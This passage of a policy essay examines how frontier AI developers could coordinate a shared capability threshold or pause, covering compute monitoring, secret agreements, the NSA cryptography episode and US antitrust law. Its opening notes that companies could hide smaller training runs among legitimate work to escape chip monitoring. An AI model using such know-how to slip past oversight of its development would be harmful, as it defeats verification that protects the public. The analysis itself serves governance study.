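Smaller runs are also easier to hide. By a rough calculation, in a little over three months, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations and 3,000 could perform 10^25. Large developers own many times that number, so they could hide a run among legitimate work. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to identify because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers. One commenter, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure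 really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more.

Chip monitoring could confirm that a company had shut down a data center or had not started an exceptionally large training run, but not that it had stopped using an existing model to design the next one.

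### What rivals can see without any agreement

Any company can buy access to a competitor's released models and test them. Public benchmarks already provide some of this testing. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Rivals could use such scores to tell whether a released model had reached a shared capability threshold, but only after its release.

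Companies also publish information about themselves. Besides its loss curve, Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, and that safety took 6% of its research computing in one week of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Rivals can follow these numbers over time, but they cannot check how Anthropic decided that Claude had "led" a task.

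A delay is harder to observe than a release. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the wait. Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A rival can give that statement more weight than an essay because false statements to investors carry legal risk.

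Rivals know least about a model between its training and its release. Anthropic's December charts included unreleased internal models from August, September and November, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. A rival that relied on those charts learned about the August model more than three months late, and in the worked game such a delay makes cheating more attractive. Leaving out internal models also affects estimates of how fast Anthropic is progressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that with only public models, one could argue that progress had been steady apart from a jump at Mythos. When METR included the internal models, it found that the pace had roughly doubled.

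## What does secrecy do to agreements among developers?

Companies hide much of their work from rivals, and rivals sometimes agree to hide something from everyone else. In a secret agreement, outsiders do not know the terms, or do not know that the agreement exists. In a public agreement to keep information secret, such as a bank's privacy policy, anyone can read the promise but not the information it protects.

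Terms can be secret or public whether or not they are written down. The US government finished a written framework for reviewing AI models in August 2026 but showed it only to invited companies. The executives who endorsed a slowdown on September 12 did so publicly but did not agree on a text.

The table compares four arrangements. One of them involves the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for code-breaking and electronic surveillance.

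| Arrangement | Does the public know it exists? | Can the public read the terms? | Can the public see the information it covers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Yes | Only a summary | No |
| US framework for reviewing models, August 2026 | Yes | No, apart from press reports | No |
| NSA request to pause cryptography research, 2026 | Since December, from press reports | No, apart from press reports | No |
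| Anthropic and OpenAI's statement on cryptography, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

### The Forum's unpublished agreement

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement. The Forum had worked with the companies' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and corrupted training data. Information about threats can include who is trying to break into a model and how.

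A shared threshold matters most for dangerous capabilities. With one, a company could warn its rivals that an unreleased model had reached a dangerous level, months before they could find out by testing the released version.

Outsiders cannot tell whether any company has to give such a warning, because the Forum has published a summary of the agreement but not its text. Sharing is voluntary according to the summary, which does not specify how quickly members should share, whether they may hold back a finding that would help a competitor, or what happens to a member that receives information but shares none.

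In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no numbers and did not name the contributing companies, so one company might have supplied almost everything. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, which would help a newcomer that currently has no access.

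Developers have good reasons to keep the material they share confidential. A collection of working jailbreaks would help people misuse the models, and a company that admits to a flaw gives its competitors something to use against it. In a brief on sharing and reporting incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. These reasons for confidentiality apply much less to the rules for exchanging the material.

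### A framework that only invited companies could read

The August 2026 framework began with a public order from President Trump on June 2. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a classified test for identifying the most capable models, and a voluntary arrangement for the government and selected "trusted partners" to examine those models before release. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the order ruled out using the arrangement as a compulsory licensing system.

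On August 4, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review its AI framework. Several had not seen the details before that day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But 高 reports that they were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details, so it is unclear how firm the agreement was.

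The terms that Nolan gathered from press reports and unnamed sources are these:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One source said that the framework did not clearly define either condition.
- A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a nearly finished form.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.

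The limit on employees is the most interesting term for a shared threshold because few safety rules cover a company's internal use of a new model before release. If the government applies the limit strictly, the review also pauses internal use for up to a month. Rivals that were not at the meeting have no text they can check to see whether internal use must pause.

Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but not whether the company submitted it for review first or what the reviewers found. The framework's text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the reviews to a secret regulatory regime.

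The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the framework is voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. Events in June support her. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it was applying.

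Smaller companies complained instead that any company not at the briefing had to decide whether to take part without having read the terms. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit a model. Being left out spares them a review, but some feared that customers would prefer models that looked government-approved. That preference would benefit a large competitor that helped shape the rules, whether or not it intended this.

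There is a reasonable case for classifying the test itself, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the limit, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials. Neither reason justifies keeping the length of the review or the rule for who decides secret. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the framework was "not a handshake deal with tech companies" but the rules for protecting the public.

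### A pause that nobody has confirmed

In the third case, Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to VandeHei, at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) privately told the government that they were progressing much faster in this area than expected. They thought it plausible that they could break the internet's encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so.

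The New York Times reported on December 3, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break cryptography. The instruction may have been a response to the NSA or OpenAI's own decision.

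If the companies complied, this was a coordinated pause of the kind that Favaro and Clark had found hard to design. But VandeHei could not establish whether they all complied. A company that stopped might not have known whether its rival had stopped, unless the NSA told it. Secrecy removed the other ways of finding out, such as a public announcement that employees or journalists could compare with what the company did.

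On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that does not mention a pause. The companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), Khaleej Times took this to mean that the tests were continuing.

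Both companies made the same promises, which outsiders can check to very different degrees.

| What both companies promised | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Move their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which does not share these weaknesses, in the first half of 2027 | Part of it: anyone can see which encryption a public website uses, but not what internal systems use |
| Restrict access to the findings and tighten security around their most capable models | Nothing, unless something leaks |
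| Add safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography | Part of it: anyone can test the models on sale, but not the internal ones |
| Withhold their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries | All of it, since publication would be obvious |

The last promise makes it harder to check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Without the dates, nobody outside can tell whether the reporting took a day or two months.

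Like the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI made these promises in parallel, not to each other.

### Silence has a price too

Of the three cases, cryptography is the best argument for secrecy, because publishing the method could help attackers before anyone had replaced the weak systems. But the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, so each month of silence gave them another month of messages sent under the old encryption. The best time to speak was probably as soon as officials could tell companies what to do. By VandeHei's account, private talks had been under way since the summer, and the public guidance came on December 2.

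Partial disclosure also caused problems. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, said that his company had been briefed on "a big deal" but that he couldn't give all the details. Official warnings appeared alongside reassurances, and rumors spread that AI was close to solving a famous mathematical problem. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Some of that might have happened after a full announcement, but investors had to guess how much the companies were leaving out.

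Secrecy weakens a threshold mainly by removing outside pressure on the company to keep to it. Suppose that in the worked game, a breach could also set off a public reaction in which the company lost 20 through departing customers, resignations and fines. A 40% chance of that reaction would cancel the 8 the company gains at first by breaking the threshold. If the threshold is secret, the chance falls to roughly the chance of a leak, because outsiders who see a company train a powerful model do not know that it had promised not to. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI, for example, depended on a published framework.

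Secret agreements can still last, as many of the illegal cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied did. But price cartels hide because the public would oppose them. Customers, journalists and voters might support a safety agreement, so developers give up more by keeping one secret.

Secret agreements also invite suspicion. Outsiders cannot tell a private meeting about dangerous models from one about prices. Gomez called the leading American developers a "cartel" when their plans for a standards body were mostly public, and he would have had a stronger case against a body with secret rules.

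### How secrets come out

Secrets rarely last as long as the people who keep them hope, and a written agreement fails differently from an unwritten one.

| | Secret written agreement | Secret unwritten understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | One copy can prove the terms | A source can offer only a recollection, which the companies can deny |
| Legal discovery | A court can order a company to produce the document | Lawyers must piece it together from messages and testimony |
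| Departing staff | They may reveal it, but the company keeps the text | They may reveal it, and the company may lose it |
| Fading memory | The text stays the same | Each side may come to remember different terms |

Reporters had the main terms of the August framework within two days of a meeting that more than ten companies attended. The cryptography findings stayed out of the press for months. One likely reason is that fewer people knew about them, although there are too few cases to be confident. A shared threshold among six developers would be hard to hide, because engineers, testers and lawyers at all six would need to know about it.

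Leaks also tend to be incomplete. The companies can't correct a mistaken report without revealing more of the secret, so rivals and investors may act on wrong information.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI is already defending a suit by California, and its dispute with Musk led it to subpoena its critics. A judge can seal trade secrets, so documents produced in a lawsuit don't always become public, but executives who sign a secret agreement should expect that an opposing lawyer may read it. This gives them a reason to write nothing down, which leaves an honest company without a document to show what it agreed to.

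Staff turnover is high enough to put unwritten agreements at risk. Nolan reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other senior researchers in August 2026 to start a company. If Google had an unwritten understanding with a rival that rested on conversations between senior researchers, departures like these could end it without anyone deciding to break it. The rival might then see Google do something the understanding ruled out and conclude that Google had cheated.

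Secrecy makes it even harder to establish later what a developer promised. Altman's promise to go slower than OpenAI otherwise could is vague, but anyone can look it up and quote it to him. If he had made it privately to Amodei, only the two of them would know firsthand what he had said, and their successors would have to rely on someone's account of it.

### Publishing the rule and protecting the evidence

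Companies could publish the threshold, the name of the judge and what a company must do once it crosses the threshold, while keeping test questions, model designs and dangerous results confidential. The judge would then announce only a verdict. The White House accord partly follows this approach. Its duties are public, and its auditors report to a committee of the company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The nuclear operators' institute kept its ratings from the public but showed them to the heads of rival companies. That arrangement would suit a threshold that developers enforce against one another.

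A draft of such rules already exists for biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme for deciding how widely to share the results of biological safety tests. The scheme weighs the benefits of openness against the risk of spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it.

In the cryptography case, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a verdict of this kind. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public learned that the companies had not made up a breakthrough to impress investors, without the method being revealed to attackers. The centre works closely with the NSA, so it was not fully independent, but it had no AI model to sell.

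A company could also make its secret evidence checkable later. It could put a test report through a hash function, which turns any document into a short digital fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint on the day it finishes the report. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents. If the company releases the report years later, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered it. This would prove that the report existed when the company published the fingerprint, but not that the company reported its results honestly.

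Even a verdict published without details reveals information. Once the NSA had announced that a weakness existed, hostile code-breakers knew there was something to find. The judge may therefore need to delay some verdicts, and a published rule could limit the delay. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for releasing their methods, and outsiders cannot tell when their reason for withholding them will no longer apply.

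## Does competition law push developers towards unwritten understandings?

Members of a price-fixing cartel write little down because documents can be used to convict them. Developers that agreed to pause development at a shared threshold would have a similar reason to avoid written records, since American competition (antitrust) law is hostile to agreements among rivals to produce less. But the law also covers unwritten agreements, so leaving a pause unwritten would only make it harder to prove.

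### Why a joint pause resembles a limit on output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. This rule applies when rivals simply agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", examining the market and the agreement's purpose, then weighing its harm to competition against its benefits.

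Suppose six developers agreed not to release any model above a certain level of hacking skill until an auditor had approved their safeguards. Their customers would get weaker models, or wait longer for them, than if the six had competed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that a court could treat such a pause as an agreement to limit output. If the court applied the per se rule, it would not consider how dangerous the models were.

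The Supreme Court made an exception to that rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned a limit on televised college football games. Limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but sports teams cannot produce a game unless they agree on some rules. The Court therefore weighed the plan's effects before striking it down. AI developers would find it harder to qualify for the exception, because each can build a model without its rivals' help. They could argue that nobody can build one safely while the others race, but the Court had already rejected a similar argument.

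In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) concludes that safety might not count as a defense even under the rule of reason. A court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The second reason is not unique to AI, though, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

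Good motives have not protected other agreements from antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering a slowdown, cites a 1990 case in which lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defense.

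Developers could still be sued if a sympathetic federal government declined to prosecute. State attorneys general can sue, as can customers and competitors, who bring most antitrust cases and can recover three times their losses.

### When companies have agreed without writing anything

A Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes defines a conspiracy as an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors. The agreement itself is the offense, so prosecutors do not have to show that the companies carried it out.

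Courts can also infer an agreement from what companies did. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. Each could see that the other seven had received it. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had agreed with one another, but they largely did what the letter asked. The Supreme Court held that it was enough for each distributor to have joined a plan that it knew depended on the others.

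Companies can behave alike without having agreed to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The US Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for doing so. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) likewise notes that independent companies may lawfully arrive at similar results by responding to the same market conditions.

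For AI developers, the line would run roughly as follows.

| What two developers do | Have they agreed? |
|---|---|
| One publishes a threshold, and the other adopts it without any contact between them | No |
| One delays a model, and the other sees this and delays its own | No |
| Their chief executives promise each other by phone that both will delay | Yes, even if neither takes notes |
| One publicly offers to slow down if others do, and the other publicly endorses the offer | Open to dispute |

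A company may lawfully watch a rival and match its conduct if it decides to do so independently. OpenAI reserves the right to loosen its safeguards if a competitor is careless. This is probably lawful because it is a plan for reacting to rivals, although such clauses can influence rivals much as an informal understanding would.

A company can still face legal trouble for an offer that no rival has accepted. In 2004, an executive of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, explained on a call with investors how the company would end a price war if its only major rival cooperated. The FTC did not claim that the rival had accepted, but it treated the statement as an invitation to collude under a separate law against unfair methods of competition, and Valassis settled. An offer to slow down for safety differs from an offer to raise prices, but a company that says it will slow down only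 if its rivals do takes a similar risk.

European law also covers coordination that stops short of an agreement. Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty bans "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. A single meeting can be enough if rivals exchange information about their plans and then act on it. Companies may still adapt to what they observe competitors doing. The same article allows some agreements that restrict competition if they promote technical progress and benefit consumers, provided the restrictions are necessary and leave real competition in place.

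### The lawsuit over the September statements

Four subscribers to AI services tested how far these rules reach when they filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. Amodei had published his essay, and three rivals had endorsed it, six days earlier. The subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

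The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or minutes. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

The plaintiffs also argue that asking for an antitrust waiver showed that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver. Two days later, Altman announced that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks.

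Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow, but object that the companies' plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Presumably, each company could slow down on its own without breaking the law.

The case has weaknesses. Endorsing an essay is not obviously a promise to follow it, and nobody named a speed that the companies would keep to. The plaintiffs also trace the coordination to the employees' joint statement in July, which asked the US government for help, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to campaign together for government action, even action that would restrict competition. The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors' response to a shared invitation was enough to establish an agreement.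 But the distributors had imposed the terms in the letter, whereas the plaintiffs would have to show that the AI companies slowed down because of a common plan.

Whatever its outcome, the suit gives executives a reason to say less in public. If they moved the same conversation to a private call, the evidence would be harder to find, but the legal problem would remain. Secrecy would also make a court more suspicious. Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, the first cartel member to confess can escape criminal charges, so each company in a secret understanding would worry that another would report it.

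### Encouragement from officials is not immunity

AI companies might be wrong to assume that the White House's request for an agreement within the industry protects them from prosecution. Oil companies made a similar assumption in the 1930s, when they propped up gasoline prices by buying surplus fuel from small refiners under what the Supreme Court described as an informal gentlemen's agreement. When the government prosecuted them, they replied that federal officials had known about and encouraged the program.

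In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the US Supreme Court ruled that encouragement from government officials did not give oil companies immunity from antitrust law, because Congress had set out a formal procedure for approving industry agreements and the companies had not used it. The fact that their agreement was unwritten did not protect them either.

The same problem could arise at the regular meetings on standards that the White House accord provides for. President Trump's support for the accord does not exempt those meetings from the Sherman Act. The accord's four layers of control carry little antitrust risk, because each company applies them to itself. The risk would grow if the signatories used a meeting to agree on how long they would all hold back their next models.

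### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Testers would check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, stop work on similar models, and withhold related research. Once told, the other developers would stop similar work too. They would all resume once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

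In the voluntary version, no company promises anything. Developers learn that a model has failed, and public pressure encourages them to pause. Felstead sees little antitrust risk as long as each company decides for itself, because there is then no agreement. But without promises from its rivals, a company lacks the reassurance that it is not pausing alone.

In the second version, the developers sign a contract with one another. They commit to outside testing, to telling the others when a model fails, and to pausing until it is safe to resume. Felstead considers the risk high because the companies would be agreeing to curtail research and supply, which could make the contract illegal per se.

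The third version replaces the joint contract with separate ones between each developer and the same auditor. Each developer promises to pause if its own model fails, or if the auditor reports that another developer's has. Felstead finds this easier to defend. If the auditor were independent and applied objective tests, the companies could argue for the rule of reason, as in the football case. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The cinema chain in *Interstate Circuit* also dealt with each distributor separately, and the Court still found a common plan.

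The fourth version is a law that requires developers to pause. Felstead sees no antitrust violation in this case, because companies that pause to comply with a law are not conspiring.

A unilateral promise can also become an agreement as companies carry it out. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to be assisted. The two companies would then have an agreement under which one stopped competing with the other.

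### The terms that make a pause work also prove it

A lasting pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, a way to check compliance, and consequences for cheating. Felstead's central point is that these terms also establish that an agreement exists and what is in it. A precise text helped companies in the worked game avoid mistaking honest conduct for cheating, but it would also spare plaintiffs in an antitrust trial from having to prove what the companies had agreed.

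A written contract to pause might not be enforceable. Courts generally refuse to enforce promises that competition law forbids, and EU law makes such agreements void. Suppose the contract included a penalty of 8, enough to cancel the first-period gain from racing. A company could race, earn its 18, and then ask the court to throw out the penalty because the contract was illegal. A written pause that courts found illegal would therefore depend on fear of retaliation, just as an unwritten one does, and it would also give prosecutors better evidence.

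Competition law does push developers away from detailed pausing contracts, but an unwritten understanding is a poor substitute. A company's lawyers would have better reason to recommend independent decisions, which are lawful, or joint work that leaves each company free to set its own pace. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. A court would view the joint research plan much more favourably.

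Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint safety work, such as testing each other's models and sharing incident reports. Companies could write down a common test and publish their results without promising to stop at any particular score. This would settle honest disagreements about who had exceeded a limit, but companies would still be tempted to exceed it. They would also need to avoid discussing prices and planned release dates, because rivals could use that information to compete less.

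Uncertainty about competition law can discourage even lawful cooperation. ICLE cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could tell one another about outsiders trying to copy their models. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust trouble may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Neither company gave that reason, and both had ordinary commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

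### Ways to make cooperation safer

Developers and governments have several ways to reduce the legal risk, but few of them would cover a promise to stop.

| Route | Could it cover a joint pause? | Would it protect against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Only if the agencies chose to address one | No |
| Business review letter | Yes, if the Justice Department had no objection | No |
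| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No, it excludes limits on output | Partly, for research that qualifies |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Possibly, if it served national defense | It provides a defense |
| New exemption from Congress | Yes, if the wording allowed it | Yes, within its limits |
| Legal duty to stop | Yes | Largely, for companies that only obey the law |

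The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. On February 23, 2026, they began asking the public what new guidelines should contain, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The Justice Department set an April 24 deadline for comments, and several respondents raised AI safety. The agencies were still working on the update in July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted.

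Restoring the old guidelines would do little to protect a pause. They offered "safety zones" to companies that together held no more than 20% of a market, and to joint research that at least three independent rivals could match. A pause among frontier developers works only if it includes nearly everyone who could catch up, so it would fall outside both zones. The market-share zone also excluded agreements that were illegal per se. Agencies could promise in new guidelines to judge safety pauses under the rule of reason, but that would not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

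A business review letter would be more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department in writing, and the department replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favorable reply states only the department's present intention, so the department could still sue later. If it declines to say, the companies could be worse off than before they asked. Felstead suggests this is one reason no frontier developer had requested a letter by 2025.

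The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets courts weigh the effects of joint research instead of condemning it automatically. Companies that notify the government can also limit private plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses, rather than triple that amount. The protection applies to companies "making or performing a contract", so the Act favors written agreements over informal ones. The Act probably covers joint development of safety tests. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses as well, if they respond to specific dangers, last for a limited time, and follow a process that outsiders can review.

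The Defense Production Act requires even more paperwork. Section 708 lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives the companies a defense against antitrust claims over actions they take under those agreements. The government must supervise the meetings and have them transcribed, and the companies must keep records of how they carry out the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. Section 708 would suit a pause in AI development with detailed rules, but the executive branch would have to start the process, and President Trump has called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

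Congress could instead create an antitrust exemption. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models. The draft covers sharing "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce those risks. That wording would let one developer warn another about a dangerous capability, but it is less clear that the two could agree to stop.

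Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. It would remove the need for an agreement among rivals. Amodei's November outline for legislation takes a similar approach, with speed limits on self-improving AI.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not have to take part in those conversations. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Lehane replied that the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety.

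Lehane and Amodei may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Lehane's view is reasonable for common tests or a standards body, although even these need care. Evan Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room than the debate suggests. Amodei's plan included limits on the pace of AI progress, and an agreement between rivals on those limits is much harder to defend. OpenAI can do without a waiver for tests and standards and still need one, or a law, for limits on pace.

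Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to a few companies writing the rules for everyone, and to letting them do it "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times. Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. But the danger he identifies is real, because the leading companies could set a threshold that they already know how to meet and their challengers do not.

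Others doubted the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Ferguson is not against cooperation between competitors, and he opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers also worried a waiver could strengthen the largest companies.

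The scope of the exemption is also in dispute. Amodei asked for a narrow one, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors. An exemption for conversations would let companies compare dangers and discuss thresholds, but they would need a broader one to promise one another to stop.

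The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance or review letters. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance because AI changes quickly and agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

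Even a narrow waiver would probably lead to more written records. If the government permitted "certain kinds of safety conversations", somebody would have to be able to show later that the executives had not also discussed prices or launch dates. A company could do that more easily with minutes of the meeting than with its executives' memories.

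## How do rival companies differ from allied governments?

Allied governments have maintained some secret agreements for decades, as well as at least one important arrangement without a treaty. AI developers that want a shared threshold but would rather not publish or sign much might find this encouraging. But governments often choose informal agreements for reasons that companies do not share, and some of their secret agreements failed badly.

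### Why governments leave agreements informal

According to *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991), informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation. They range from spoken deals to detailed texts that a president can sign without the legislature's ratification. A treaty makes a promise more credible by staking the country's reputation on it, but that risk to reputation is also why governments often avoid treaties.

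One attraction of informal agreements is speed. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests took eight years to negotiate. SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles and bombers, took seven, and the US Senate never ratified it. The two sides had to resolve the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 much faster, and they did so informally. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, while American officials privately indicated that they "expected" to remove their own missiles from Turkey. This wording let Washington make a concession without a visible promise. Anthropic used the same word in June 2026 about slowing down if others did.

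Informal agreements are also easier to keep quiet, change or abandon. According to Lipson, this ambiguity is why governments find them useful.

Political scientists call an agreement "hard law" if it is binding and precise and gives an outside body authority over disputes. "Soft law" is weaker on at least one of these points. It lets governments agree more quickly, give up less independence, and learn how a problem develops before committing themselves further. AI developers also have reason to learn before committing further, because nobody knows which thresholds will make sense for next year's models. But they have much less independence to protect than governments do, since national laws already govern them.

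### A spoken promise about Greenland

A court can hold a government to an informal statement. In 1919, Denmark asked Norway not to obstruct its plans for Greenland, and Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told the Danish envoy that his government would make no difficulties. Denmark later asked for the pledge in writing, but according to the Barents Observer, Norway refused to give it if Norwegians would lose the right to hunt and fish in East Greenland. Denmark extended its control anyway, relying on what Ihlen had said.

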